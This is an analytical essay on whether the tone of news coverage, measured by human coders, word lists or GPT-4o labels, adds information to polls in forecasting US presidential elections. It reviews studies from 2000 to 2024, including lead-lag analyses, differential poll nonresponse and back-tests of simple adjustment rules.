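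The project also scores headlines separately from their articles. In 2024, headlines leaned more Republican than the articles did. Political articles leaned slightly Democratic on average, while their headlines were close to neutral. The gap was widest in business and economic news. Headlines and articles had about the same average tone, which Haider and colleagues take as a sign that the gap in lean is not simply due to headlines being short.

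Tohidi and Haider, in *Don't Judge a News Story by its Headline*, found in an earlier set of 34,000 articles that headlines also tended to lean less in either direction. They cite a Fox News story about a Biden speech, which had a fairly mild headline above an article attacking his policies and age.

An index built from headlines can therefore differ from one built from full articles. A constant gap would do little harm to a forecast, because the constant *a* in a regression on past races would absorb it. A gap that varies by topic is a bigger problem, because a month dominated by economic news could move a headline index towards Republicans even if the slant of the articles had not changed.

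### Agreement with human coders

The table shows how closely automatic labels matched human labels. Kappa measures agreement on categories, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance.

| Source | Labels | Material | Method and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tambe and Friedman | GDELT tone, positive or negative | 243 articles about China | 79.4% agreement | not given |
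| Haider and colleagues | GPT-4o, article tone | 50 articles | correlation 0.79 | correlation 0.77 |
| Haider and colleagues | GPT-4o, article lean | 50 articles | correlation 0.80 | correlation 0.76 |
| Haider and colleagues | GPT-4o, sentence tone | 1,011 sentences | kappa 0.51 | kappa 0.49 |
| Burnham and colleagues | GPT-4o, whether a statement fits a text | 400 political documents | kappa 0.85 | not given |

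GPT-4o agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. Part of the remaining disagreement arises because careful readers differ over how negative a story is. The correlations may be higher than they would be for ordinary news, because the researchers chose the 50 articles to cover the full range of both scales, and clearly slanted articles are easier to rank than the many near the middle.

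The result of a label check can also depend on whether raters see the model's label first. In an earlier version of the paper, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) showed raters the model's label for each sentence and let them change it. The raters accepted 97% of the tone labels. When a new group labelled sentences without seeing the model's answer, kappa was only 0.51. The two figures are not directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is common when most sentences are neutral. But raters who see an answer first also tend to accept it, so labelling without it is the better test.

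The GDELT figure comes from Tambe and Friedman's *GDELT dataset appendix* (2022). Their coders had only two options, so guessing would have matched them about half the time. Word lists have done worse in other tests. In *What's the Tone?* (2020), Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues compared five ready-made sentiment tools with hand-coded Dutch economic news and judged them mostly unreliable for research.

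An election index needs to measure tone towards a presidential candidate in campaign news, and none of the checks in the table tests this. Good agreement on the tone of whole articles does not establish that a method measures tone towards a candidate accurately, as the two Biden headlines show.

### Building an index from ten headlines

Even with perfect labels, the final number depends on how the researcher combines them. Suppose a candidate named Rivera is running against Cole, and three outlets publish these headlines in one day. The newspaper has an audience of 2 million, the network 3 million and the cable channel 5 million.

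| Outlet | Headline | Label for Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Police chiefs back Rivera's plan to fight crime | Positive |
| Newspaper | Rivera widens lead in national poll | Positive |
| Newspaper | Rivera to give economic speech in Ohio | Neutral |
| Newspaper | Rivera struggles to explain trade plan | Negative |
| Network | New survey puts Rivera ahead in Michigan | Positive |
| Network | Rivera draws praise for storm response | Positive |
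| Network | Rivera and Cole agree on debate date | Neutral |
| Cable channel | Rivera picks new campaign manager | Neutral |
| Cable channel | Rivera dodges questions about donors | Negative |
| Cable channel | Senators attack Rivera's record on taxes | Negative |

Four of the ten headlines are positive, three neutral and three negative, so net tone is 40% − 30% = +10 percentage points. The next table changes one choice at a time.

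| Choice | Net tone |
|---|---|
| All ten headlines, counted equally | +10.0 |
| Without the neutral headlines | +14.3 |
| Without the cable channel | +42.9 |
| Without the network | −14.3 |
| Outlets weighted by audience | −8.3 |
| Without the two poll stories | −12.5 |

The choice of outlets affects the tone score most, and this is also true of large automated collections such as GDELT. Haider and colleagues note that these collections over-represent publishers without paywalls and usually treat a story at the top of a homepage the same as one deep in the site.

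To weight by audience, the researcher calculates a net score for each outlet (+25 for the newspaper, +66.7 for the network and −66.7 for the cable channel) and averages them in proportion to audience. The cable channel has half the total audience, so the result is negative. This weighting makes sense if tone predicts votes because coverage persuades people. If tone predicts votes because reporters notice things about a campaign that polls miss, a small newspaper with good reporters should perhaps get more weight than a large channel.

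Leaving out neutral headlines moves the score further from zero without changing its sign, so an index that leaves them out may not be comparable with one that counts them. Patterson reports that coverage of Bernie Sanders in the 2016 primaries was 54% positive and 46% negative, a net score of +8. Those percentages leave out stories without a clear tone. If half of all the stories about Sanders had lacked a clear tone, a net score that counted them, as the Yale tracker's does, would have been +4.

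The poll stories matter most for forecasting. Including them makes Rivera's coverage look favourable rather than unfavourable. Such stories carry polling errors into an index, and they are common. In 2024 the ten publishers in the Media Bias Detector's data ran more than four times as many articles about the horse race, meaning who was ahead and why, as about all policy topics combined.

Deleting stories that mention a poll would not remove all the influence of a candidate's standing on the tone of coverage. Patterson argues that reporters frame their stories around whether a candidate is gaining or losing ground. In the first four Republican contests of 2016, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio finished within 5 points of each other every time and won similar numbers of delegates, but Cruz's coverage was 55% positive and Rubio's was 61% negative. Patterson attributes the difference largely to Cruz's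 win in Iowa, since Rubio won none of the four. The tone of a story about Rubio's "struggling" campaign might reflect his standing in the race even if the story mentions no poll.

Labels can also be debatable. The last headline reports an attack by senators, and a coder who asks what the author believes might call it neutral, which would raise net tone from +10 to +20. One label hardly matters in an index of thousands of headlines, but a rule about how to treat quoted criticism affects many labels in the same direction. Texts with two speakers are also hard for software. On posts that quote and answer someone else's post, Burnham and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading language model in 2024, scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their larger model, trained on posts of this kind, scored 0.88.

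A presidential index also needs Cole's coverage. Most political news is negative, so a score of −10 might be good by comparison. Researchers usually look at the gap between the candidates or at changes over time, and both require using the same rules throughout.

Together, these choices can change the sign of the score. Without the network, the poll stories and the neutral headlines, Rivera's net tone is −50. With the poll stories, but without the cable channel and the neutral headlines, it is +60. A researcher who tried many versions against past elections could easily find one that seemed to predict them. In *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries*, Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) tested the link between news sentiment and presidential approval with 37 word-list scores and found that its statistical significance varied with the score they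 used. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the outlets, weights and labelling rules before looking at any election results.

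## Does the tone of coverage move before the polls or after them?

A tone index gives a forecaster early notice only if it moves before the polls. Most of the direct evidence on which moves first comes from 2016, and it suggests that tone follows the polls more than it leads them.

### Leads, lags and trends

Researchers correlate the daily tone of coverage with daily polls from the same campaign, shifting one series against the other a day at a time. Tone leads the polls by five days if it correlates best with the polls from five days later, and follows them if it correlates best with the polls from five days earlier.

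Two series that both trend will correlate even if nothing connects them. Suppose a candidate's poll share and net tone each rise by 3 points over 60 days, with independent random daily noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. Their correlation is still about 0.43, because both are higher at the end than at the start. Shifting either series by five days leaves a correlation of about 0.39, so a researcher could wrongly report that tone leads the polls or that it follows them.

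One remedy is detrending, which means fitting a straight line to each series and keeping only the deviations from it. This isn't enough if a series wanders without returning to any line, because two unrelated wandering series can also show large correlations. In that case, the remedy is to compare day-to-day changes instead of levels.

Polling averages also lag behind opinion, because each poll takes several days to conduct, comes out later, and is then averaged with older polls. If a scandal changes opinion and coverage on the same day, the coverage will seem to move several days before opinion.

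### The 2016 general election

*Mass Media and Electoral Preferences During the 2016 US Presidential Race*, by Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, compares the tone of coverage in nine newspapers with a daily series pooled from commercial polls, mostly over the last 200 days of the campaign. Some events moved both series, including the party conventions and FBI director James Comey's first intervention in the controversy over Hillary Clinton's emails. Tone both led and followed voters' preferences through much of the campaign, but the evidence that it followed was more robust. In the final weeks, the study found little or no effect of coverage on preferences.

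Wlezien and Soroka (2019) then published a correction about the weeks after Labor Day, the early-September holiday that traditionally opens the autumn campaign. The original article had reported positive correlations between the polls on a given day and tone a week or more later, which made autumn coverage appear to follow the polls. But both series had drifted slightly upwards towards the end of the campaign, and the article had not removed the drift. The table gives the correlations at five-day steps.

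| Timing of tone | Original | Both series detrended | Detrended tone, daily change in polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days after the polls | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5 days after | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Same day | −0.02 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5 days before | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| 10 days before | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

Detrending shrank the positive correlations until none differed significantly from zero. It made the negative ones stronger, and some were statistically significant. Taken literally, the negative correlations mean that good news for Clinton was followed by a fall in her polls over the next week. Wlezien and Soroka doubted this too, because a test could not rule out that the polls were drifting randomly rather than following a trend line. When they used daily changes in the polls instead, the correlations switched between positive and negative with little pattern. They concluded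 that there was little evidence of any connection between coverage and preferences in the autumn of 2016.

The correction does not change the results for the longer campaign, and the relationship was clearest in the months before autumn. An index of tone might therefore help predict where summer polls are heading. But in this study tone did not move ahead of the polls in October and November, when a forecaster working on election eve would need it to.

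### Sentiment and topics

*Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis*, by Federico Albanese and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same race. It uses 15,175 articles from the New York Times, Fox News, CNN and USA Today, and 263 national polls taken between late July and Election Day. The team removed linear trends before calculating correlations.

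Sentiment alone did not explain the movements in the polls. On average, even Fox News covered Clinton more favourably than Donald Trump, yet more Fox coverage of either candidate was associated with a smaller Clinton lead. In the other three outlets, more coverage of either candidate was associated with a larger Clinton lead.

To help make sense of this, the team sorted the articles by topic and compared each outlet's coverage of each topic with Clinton's lead up to 20 days later. More coverage of her emails or her family's foundation correlated with a smaller lead (−0.40 to −0.54), and more coverage of the economy with a larger one (0.40 to 0.59). The sentiment of stories on a topic usually matched the direction of the correlation. Stories about the emails, for example, were unfavourable to her. The exception was immigration, where sentiment favoured Clinton but her lead shrank when there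 were more stories.

The team then ran a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another. They found an improvement for four of the five topics in at least one outlet. For example, changes in Fox's coverage of the emails predicted changes in Clinton's lead 19 days later.

These results are weaker evidence for a tone index than they first appear. The Granger test used the amount of coverage of each topic, not its sentiment. It tested only whether coverage predicted the polls, so it can't show whether coverage responded to them. Five topics, four outlets and lags of up to 20 days allow about 400 combinations, and at the team's 1% threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant results if the tests were independent. The team also required each result to agree with its earlier correlations, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but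 those correlations came from the same data. The 19-day lag is also hard to reconcile with the team's suggestion that the emails were decisive in the last days, because any polls 19 days after the final week's coverage would have come after the election.

### Earlier races and the midterms

In *Balancing Act*, Weikert (2013) measured the share and tone of each candidate's coverage on NBC's evening news and in the New York Times during the four general elections from 1996 to 2008, and compared both with support in polls about a week later. Tone had a statistically significant link with later support in 1996 and 2000, but not in 2004 or 2008. Share of coverage did slightly better, with a link in the expected direction in all four years, but the link was significant at the usual 5% level only in 2004.

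The effects were also small. A 10-point advantage in share of coverage was associated with at most 0.1 of a point more support, while the polls can be off by 2 or 3 points. Any effect of tone would have been hard to detect, because the two candidates' coverage tended to become more positive or more negative at the same time.

To get round this, Weikert picked out the 88 of 344 days on which tone clearly favoured one candidate. Support moved towards that candidate on about 80% of them, compared with 57% agreement on days when tone was balanced. That is the best result for tone in any of these studies. However, the support figures were five-day averages, so neighbouring days share much of their polling data and the 88 days are not independent tests.

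Weikert also found that coverage was linked more strongly to later polls than to polls from the same day, and took this as a sign that coverage moved first. But the delay in polling could produce the same pattern.

Midterm elections show a different problem, because the normal level of tone can change. In *How President Trump helped the media lose the 2018 midterm elections*, Soroka (2018) examined about 90,000 stories from 17 newspapers, covering September and October of every midterm year since 2002. Soroka used word lists to score each sentence that mentioned Democrats or Republicans, then calculated the gap between the parties' scores. In the four midterms from 2002 to 2014, the party with the better coverage tended to gain votes. Soroka thinks coverage was at least as likely to have reflected the state of politics as to have changed opinion.

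In 2018, coverage was more favourable to Republicans than to Democrats. Based on the earlier midterms, this implied that the Democratic vote share would fall by 3 to 4 points, but it rose. Tone and polls still moved together from day to day, with both shifting towards the Democrats in early September, away from them until early October, and then towards them again.

Soroka's tentative explanation is that newspapers repeated President Trump's attacks on Democrats. A word list counts a reported attack as negative for its target, regardless of what the newspaper or its readers think of the attack. An index built this way might still track the ups and downs of one campaign, but a forecaster who fitted an equation to the four earlier midterms would have predicted the wrong direction in 2018.

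*Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2024) found a similar relationship outside elections. News about defence, welfare and health care mostly reflected public preferences and government policy.

### Nomination contests

The tone of coverage can more easily change before the polls do in nomination contests than in the general election. The candidates all belong to one party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them and may know little about most of the candidates. Polls can swing widely as a result.

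*The Gamble*, John Sides and Lynn Vavreck's 2013 book about the 2012 election, describes a common sequence of discovery, scrutiny and decline. A little-known candidate does something newsworthy, gets a burst of coverage and rises in the polls. The rise prompts reporters to look into the candidate's record and rivals to attack. Coverage and poll numbers then both fall. The Conversation's *How media coverage of presidential primaries fails voters and has helped Trump* gives Herman Cain and Rick Santorum as examples from 2012, when Mitt Romney led the polls on average but several rivals briefly surged. Ben Carson followed a milder version of the sequence in the 2016 race.

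The press discovered Trump in 2015, but his support did not then decline. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Pre-Primary News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Race*, heavy, positive coverage came before his rise in the polls. Nieman Reports' *To Stay Relevant, Newsrooms Rethink Campaign Coverage* cites a count in which Trump received between 40% and 50% of the coverage of all Republican candidates from July to mid-October 2015. Nieman Lab reported that by the last quarter of 2015, each candidate's share of online news mentions matched their standing in national primary polls almost exactly, but a match at one point in time can't show whether coverage or polls moved first.

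Reuning and Dietrich (2018), in *Media Coverage, Public Interest, and Support in the 2016 Republican Invisible Primary*, tested whether coverage moved before the polls or after them. For eight Republican candidates, they built three daily series from June 2015 to January 2016: mentions on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC; Google searches; and support in about 200 national polls. Their model predicted each series from the past of all three, so it could detect influence in any direction. More coverage led to more searches for every candidate, but it led to more support only for Trump, and only modestly. They found little sign that support or searches drove coverage.

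Reuning and Dietrich estimated each day's support from polls spread over three weeks. This smoothing would make a sudden change in opinion look gradual, so the exact timing is less certain.

Most of this evidence concerns the amount of coverage. Zachary Scott, a political scientist interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Do the Media Drive Presidential Primaries*, says Sides and Vavreck's model is also about quantity. Net tone is a difference between percentages, so it doesn't measure quantity. A candidate with three positive stories and one negative has the same net tone as a candidate with 300 positive and 100 negative.

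Tone in primaries also depends on expectations. In 1976 Jimmy Carter won 26% in the Iowa caucuses, behind "undecided" at 37%, but the press declared him the winner and gave him heavy coverage. Clinton won three of the first four Democratic contests in 2016, yet Patterson found that 56% of the statements about her with a clear tone in that period were negative, because reporters had expected her to win by more. Trump's coverage was 53% positive while the Republican race was open. It became 61% negative after his last rivals withdrew in early May, so a tone index would have fallen just as he secured the nomination.

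### When bad news changes who answers

Even when tone leads the polls, it may predict a change in who answers them. Suppose voters divide evenly between two candidates, and 80 of every 1,000 on each side normally agree to be interviewed. After a bad week for the first candidate, only 76 of every 1,000 of her discouraged supporters agree, while 84 of every 1,000 of her opponent's do. Because of this differential nonresponse, the poll now has her behind by 5 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

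In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) argued that changes in who answered the polls produced most of the swing after the first presidential debate of 2012, which commentators widely thought Barack Obama had lost to Mitt Romney. Obama had led by about 4 points in mid-September. In the week after the debate, Romney led in nine of twelve polls. The Pew Research Center's polls went from a 9-point Obama lead to a tie. Over the same polls, the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who recalled voting for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%.

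Those figures aren't conclusive, because Pew interviewed different people each time, and people sometimes misremember their votes. The researchers therefore used a survey on the Xbox gaming platform, which let the same people answer repeatedly. They analyzed 83,283 people who had responded before the debate and had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined. The sample was 93% male and mostly under 30, so the researchers divided it into small groups, estimated support in each, and weighted the groups to match the 2008 electorate.

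With the panel weighted by age, sex, race, education and state, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as in the published polls. With party, ideology and past vote added to the weighting, it fell by only 2 to 3 points. Democrats had become less willing to take part than demographically similar Republicans, and ordinary weighting could not correct for that. About 0.5% of the panel moved from Obama to Romney around the debate, and 0.2% moved the other way.

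A separate panel run by RAND, a research organisation, supports this reading. RAND paid panel members for each interview and about 80% responded, which left little room for discouraged supporters to drop out. The panel's estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote never fell below 51%, while Pew's fell from 55% to 48%.

The same thing seems to have happened in 2016. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that Trump supporters became more likely to answer polls after the Republican convention, and Democrats after theirs. MysteryPollster describes an analysis by Alan Abramowitz in which Clinton's support before and after the conventions varied with the mix of Democrats and Republicans in each sample. *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022) quotes Palko's suggestion from 2012 that supporters of a candidate who is rising in the polls are happier and so more likely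 to respond, which would raise that candidate's numbers further.

If good news makes a candidate's supporters more willing to answer polls, tone will lead the polls without helping to predict the result. A study that treats polls as a measure of opinion could then mistake an effect of coverage on survey response for an effect on voters' opinions.

It also suggests using tone in the opposite way from usual. When coverage of a candidate has just turned sharply positive, a forecaster could treat part of any rise in that candidate's polls as false and remove it. In a regression of the election result on the polling average and tone, the coefficient on tone would then be negative.

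None of the studies of tone described here tests this. Gelman and colleagues based their correction on party, ideology and past vote, not news coverage. A test would need to check whether changes in tone predict changes in the partisan mix of successive polls by the same firm, and then whether adjusting for tone improves on weighting by past vote. Many pollsters now weight by past vote, which deals with much of the problem directly. Tone could still help if enthusiasm varied among people with the same past vote.

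The adjustment could also go too far. In the Xbox data, 2 to 3 points of Obama's six-point drop remained after the correction, so a forecaster who dismissed the whole drop would have missed a real change. False swings may also be brief. By the third debate, on 22 October, Democrats were answering the Xbox survey as often as they had before the first debate. A correction based on tone would therefore matter most to a final forecast if a burst of news came in the last days of the campaign.

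## Would news tone have improved forecasts of past presidential races?

In 2000, 2016, 2020 and 2024, national polls overestimated the candidate who had better coverage in most of the outlets studied. Adjusting the polls further towards that candidate would have made a forecast worse. In 2008 the polls were close to the result, so there was little error to correct.

### The record since 2000

A simple check is to shift the final national polling margin one point toward the candidate with the higher net tone. Tone helped if the new margin is closer to the popular vote margin. The check uses only the direction of the tone gap because researchers counted different outlets in different years, so the sizes aren't comparable.

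Patterson's *News Coverage of the 2016 General Election* covers five newspapers and five television newscasts from early August to the day before the election. Excluding neutral stories, about a third of the total, Hillary Clinton's coverage was 36% positive and 64% negative, a net tone of −28. Donald Trump's was 23% positive and 77% negative, a net tone of −54. Clinton's net tone was 26 points higher than Trump's.

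For 2020, *A Tale of Two Elections* (Patterson, 2020) compared the main evening newscasts of CBS and Fox News. The 2000 figures are from a Pew study that Patterson cites. The gap below again leaves out neutral stories. For 2024, *Study finds media coverage of the 2024 presidential race favored political spectacle* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a word-list analysis of five newspapers.

| Election | Coverage counted | Better net tone | Final national polls | Popular vote | Poll error, Democrat's margin | Effect of leaning towards the better-covered candidate |
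|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Pew study, October | Bush by 28 | Bush slightly ahead | Gore +0.5 | Positive | Further from the result |
| 2008 | Several counts | Obama | Obama about +7 | Obama +7 | Near zero | Little change, or slightly further |
| 2016 | Ten outlets, autumn | Clinton by 26 | Clinton +3.1 | Clinton +2.1 | −1.0 | Further |
| 2020 | CBS | Biden by 168 | Biden +8.2 | Biden +4.5 | −3.7 | Further |
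| 2020 | Fox News | Trump by 2 | Biden +8.2 | Biden +4.5 | −3.7 | Closer, but the gap is tiny |
| 2024 | Five newspapers | Harris | Harris +1.0 | Trump +1.5 | −2.5 | Further |

The poll margins for 2016, 2020 and 2024 are each election's result plus the average national lean that Pasek and colleagues calculated. The margins for 2000 and 2008 are approximate.

In 2000, news tone would have moved a forecast towards George W. Bush, who became president, but away from the popular vote, which Al Gore won narrowly. Pew found that Gore's coverage was 56% negative and 13% positive, against 49% and 24% for Bush. Patterson ranks that campaign as the most negative on record, because reporters questioned Gore's honesty and Bush's intelligence.

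Barack Obama in 2008 was the only nominee between 1984 and 2016 whose coverage was substantially more positive than negative, and he won by the largest margin in the table. Tone therefore pointed to the right winner, but the polls did too, and they also had his margin about right.

The 2024 row uses the weakest measure. A team led by Ayse Lokmanoglu of Boston University collected 37,321 articles that named Joe Biden, Trump or Kamala Harris in the headline or opening lines. Articles that mentioned Trump were consistently negative for most of the period before the election, while those that mentioned Harris, or Harris and Biden together, were slightly positive. The word list measured sentiment rather than stance, and a report of a criminal trial contains negative words even if the reporter takes no side. One of the five main topics was the Trump family's legal cases. Articles that named politicians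 from both parties were also persistently negative, probably because they described conflict.

The team also chose mostly centrist and centre-left papers and left out right-leaning outlets. Coverage of Harris improved for a while after the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, an improvement Dolan links to the honeymoon new candidates often enjoy. A forecaster who took it as a sign of support the polls had missed would have added to a lead the polls already overstated.

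The table leaves out 2004 and 2012 because Media Tenor, the firm behind Patterson's data, published charts of the tone of candidates' coverage for those years but no percentages. The omission matters most for 2012, when national polls understated Obama by 3 points. If his coverage was more positive than Mitt Romney's, shifting the forecast towards him would have made it more accurate, and the record would look less one-sided.

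### How stories about the polls shape tone

Much of the tone gap in these races came from horse-race stories. In the autumn of 2016, Clinton's horse-race coverage was 62% positive, because she led in nearly every poll, while Trump's was 78% negative. On subjects that bear on fitness for office, such as policy, character and leadership, coverage of both candidates was 87% negative and 13% positive. A forecaster who counted only those subjects would have found no gap and would not have adjusted the polls.

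The coding rules make this almost inevitable. Media Tenor's staff rate a report by whether the candidate would welcome it, regardless of whether it is true. Candidates welcome stories that they are ahead in the polls, so polls that overstate a candidate's lead make the coverage more favourable. In 2020 three-quarters of CBS reports on Biden were about the horse race, and 98% of those with a clear tone were positive, which explains most of his overall figure of 89% positive. Biden's actual lead was about half as large as the polls showed.

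The pattern was similar in 2008. According to the Pew Research Center, 76% of front-page newspaper stories that featured John McCain prominently were about the horse race. Of those horse-race stories, 5% were positive and 73% were negative. Obama's coverage was more favorable in horse-race stories than in newspaper stories overall.

As in the primaries, horse-race tone also responds to changes in the polls. Patterson notes that a leader who is slipping gets bad stories and a trailing candidate who is catching up gets good ones. A tone index can therefore move sharply when the polls move a little, without adding any information to the polling average.

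Excluding horse-race coverage does not produce a usable signal for 2020 either. On the remaining subjects, CBS's coverage of Biden was about three to two positive and its coverage of Trump nineteen to one negative, a gap in net tone (positive minus negative) of about 110 points in Biden's favour. Fox's coverage was 42% positive for Trump and 15% positive for Biden, a gap of 54 points in Trump's favour. The polls needed correcting towards Trump that year, so an index built from Fox alone would have helped and one built from CBS alone would have hurt, but forecasters had no reason before the election to choose Fox.

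Some of Fox's more optimistic horse-race coverage of Trump recalled that the 2016 polls had been wrong and suggested that he might beat the polls again. He did outperform his polls, but he lost the election. Forecasters could already see from the 2016 results that polls had missed Trump voters, so they didn't need a tone index to learn this.

### Choosing the dates and the outlets

For 2016, the answer also depends on when the counting starts. Over the whole campaign, from January 2015, Trump's coverage was 44% positive and Clinton's 38%. Leaning towards Trump on that basis would have moved the forecast closer to the result, but largely by accident, because his favourable coverage came from the nomination contest.

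The result is the opposite over a shorter window. Media Tenor's *Did CNN create a self-fulfilling prophecy on Nov 8* (2016), published a week after the election, covers the 31 days to 6 November and finds that Trump had the better tone on only four. Media Tenor sells the measure it is reporting on. Patterson used the same firm's coding, so the two reports aren't independent evidence. The daily figures also rest on only about 40 reports per candidate.

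Media Tenor concluded that voters follow news sentiment and questioned why CNN had presented the 2016 race as close. It was close, with Clinton winning the popular vote by 2.1 points and losing the Electoral College. The firm also reports that her advantage in tone from October onwards was larger than any candidate's in the four previous elections. In one of those, 2008, Obama won the popular vote by more than three times her margin, so a larger lead in tone did not come with a wider margin.

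The same document shows how much the choice of outlet matters. In the first week of November, ABC, CBS, NBC and the *Wall Street Journal* all covered Clinton more favorably than Trump, but CNN covered Trump more favorably. Patterson also found that, over the autumn, coverage of Clinton was 53% negative in the *Los Angeles Times*, 77% in the *Washington Post* and 81% on Fox.

A forecaster could avoid some of these problems by following the same outlet from one election to the next. On Fox, Trump's advantage in tone over the Democratic nominee fell from about 14 points in 2016 to 2 in 2020. This shift was in the right direction, since the Democrat's popular-vote margin grew from 2.1 points to 4.5. But the Democrat's lead in the polls had grown from 3.1 points to 8.2, which already overstated the gain. Because tone moved in the same direction as the polls, it did not indicate that they were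 too high.

The change in news tone late in the 2016 campaign looks more promising for forecasting than the level of tone. Trump's two best weeks of coverage that autumn were the last two. In the final week, after the FBI director announced that investigators had found new emails, stories about Clinton's alleged scandals took up more than a third of her coverage. Voters who decided late favoured Trump in the states that settled the election, so a forecaster who shifted towards the candidate whose coverage was improving would have moved in the right direction.

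The polls moved too, however. Patterson notes that reporters covered the FBI announcement mainly in terms of how it would affect Clinton's poll numbers, then reported new polls in which her support was slipping. Late changes in tone would be useful only if they showed something those polls missed. Wlezien and Soroka found little connection between tone and preferences in those weeks, and a forecaster who picks a rule after seeing how one race ended can't use that race alone to show that the rule works.

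### Did better coverage of the Democrat go with polls that overstated the Democrat?

News tone would have improved forecasts in 2016, 2020 and 2024, when the polls overstated the candidate with the better coverage. The same happened in 2000, when that candidate was the Republican. If tone and poll errors were unrelated, this would happen in all four races only one time in 16.

That calculation wrongly treats the four races as independent. Trump ran in three of them, and each time he attracted unusually hostile coverage and the polls missed some of his supporters, so those three races are closer to one observation than to three. With two independent races, a match in both would happen by chance one time in four.

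Three explanations could account for the pattern. The first is that reporters follow the polls, so whichever candidate the polls overstate also gets better horse-race stories. The second is the explanation from the 2012 debate, that good news may make a candidate's supporters more willing to answer polls. The third is that Trump's voters avoid pollsters for reasons unrelated to coverage, while his conduct earns him bad press. Only the first two would carry over to a race without him.

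Either of the first two would justify giving tone a negative weight, as in the earlier example of a signal that repeats and exaggerates the polls' errors. In the three Trump races alone, the national polls missed the margin by an average of 2.4 points. Moving each forecast one point towards the candidate with more positive coverage raises the average miss to 3.4 points, and moving it one point away lowers it to 1.4.

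A forecaster who ignored the news and took one point off the Democrat every time would have gained just as much. The Democrat had the better tone in all three races, so the data cannot separate an effect of tone from a constant lean in the polls. The tone rule and the constant adjustment differ in 2000, when Bush had the better tone. Moving the forecast away from Bush would have helped, while taking a point off Gore would have hurt. In 2008 both rules would have taken a point off Obama and made an accurate forecast worse. One race in which the rules disagree is not enough to choose between them.

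Patterson also suggests that when the press criticises everyone, some voters conclude that things are going badly and turn against the party in power. If so, a forecaster should look at the combined tone of both nominees' coverage and, when it is very negative, lean against the president's party. Of the campaigns with tone figures, 2000 and 2016 were the most negative, and Democrats held the White House in both. Leaning against them would have moved forecasts in the right direction in 2016, when polls overstated their nominee, but in the wrong direction in 2000, when polls understated him.

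### The amount of coverage

In the same races, the amount of coverage was a better guide to the polls' errors than its tone. Trump received 15% more coverage than Clinton in the autumn of 2016. In the 2020 general election, Fox ran about three reports on Trump for every two on Biden, and CBS ran two for every one. In 2000, Gore received 29% of the campaign coverage and Bush 24%, by Pew's count. The polls understated support for the more heavily covered candidate in all three elections, so shifting the forecasts towards that candidate would have improved them.

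This is weak evidence, because it comes from a second measure tried on the same few races, and Trump accounts for two of them. There is some reason to think the amount of coverage matters, though. Barari and Rothschild (2021), in *How Republicans and Incumbents Dominate Earned Media in Elections*, estimated its effect on votes using transcripts from 2,204 local television stations between 2014 and 2020. They compared neighbouring counties in the same state but different television markets. These counties tend to have similar voters but get different local news, so a difference in how they vote is more likely to reflect the coverage.

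House candidates who led by 100 news broadcasts over two months tended to win a slightly larger share of the county's vote. The estimates for presidential races were mixed, and some were negative. Coverage in the last week appeared to matter more. In presidential races, a 100-broadcast lead that week was associated with a county margin nearly 4 points larger, while the same lead over two months was associated with almost no difference. The presidential data cover only three candidates in two elections. Campaigns may also seek out coverage where they expect to do well, although comparing neighbouring counties is meant to reduce that problem.

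Tone made little difference in Barari and Rothschild's study. The effect of coverage grew slightly when broadcasts used more emotional language, whether positive or negative. They did not compare their results with polls.

They also found that local news is much more positive than national news. Between 40% and 60% of broadcasts about candidates had a net positive tone and only 10% to 20% a net negative one, although their word lists may not be comparable with Media Tenor's human coding. An index that mixed local stations with national newspapers could therefore rise or fall just because the mix changed.

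### Headlines since 1980

A measure that used the same method in every election would avoid many of the comparisons above. *Reading Between the Headlines*, presented at a conference in April 2026, has one, which uses a language model to score newspaper headlines about presidential candidates from 1980 to 2024, a period with 12 elections. The one-sentence conference summary reports that tone reflects the quality of the candidates, shapes voters' impressions, predicts elections and varies with newspapers' editorial leanings, but the summary does not mention polls.

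Saying that news tone "predicts elections" could mean that it correlates with the vote, that it has picked past winners, or that it improves on the polls. Only the last would help a forecaster. The candidate who leads the final polls usually wins and usually gets better horse-race stories, so a tone index would predict most elections even if it contained no information beyond the polls.

If news tone reflects candidates' quality, as the summary puts it, tone adds information to polls only when reporters notice strengths and weaknesses before voters do. That seems unlikely by the end of a general election, after months of coverage.

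Twelve elections are too few for a precise answer, as they were when Erikson and Wlezien tested betting prices against polls. Coverage has also become more hostile over time. Patterson calculates that negative coverage of nominees was 19 percentage points higher in the six campaigns before 2020 than in the six before those. The gap between the two candidates' scores is therefore a safer measure than either score alone.

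A language model trained on recent text has been exposed to the results of all these elections, unlike human coders in 1980. This could lead it to label an ambiguous headline about Michael Dukakis, the Democrat who lost in 1988, more negatively than it otherwise would, making tone look more predictive than it was. Researchers could test for this by replacing the candidates' names and checking whether the labels change.

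### Economic news as a stand-in for fundamentals

A forecaster could also measure the tone of economic news, rather than of candidate coverage, and use it in place of the economic statistics in a fundamentals model. This is appealing because the press appears to follow the aspects of the economy that voters judge.

Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien (2015), in *The media and public opinion react to changes in economic conditions*, compared more than 30,000 stories from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* with economic indicators over 30 years. Tone followed changes in the economy more than its level, and leading indicators more than indicators of the economy's present or past state. During the Great Recession, tone improved while the economy was still declining, and the improvement matched the change in the leading indicators. *A Cross-National Analysis of the Causes and Consequences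 of Economic News* found that tone and public opinion also reflect future economic change in Britain and Canada.

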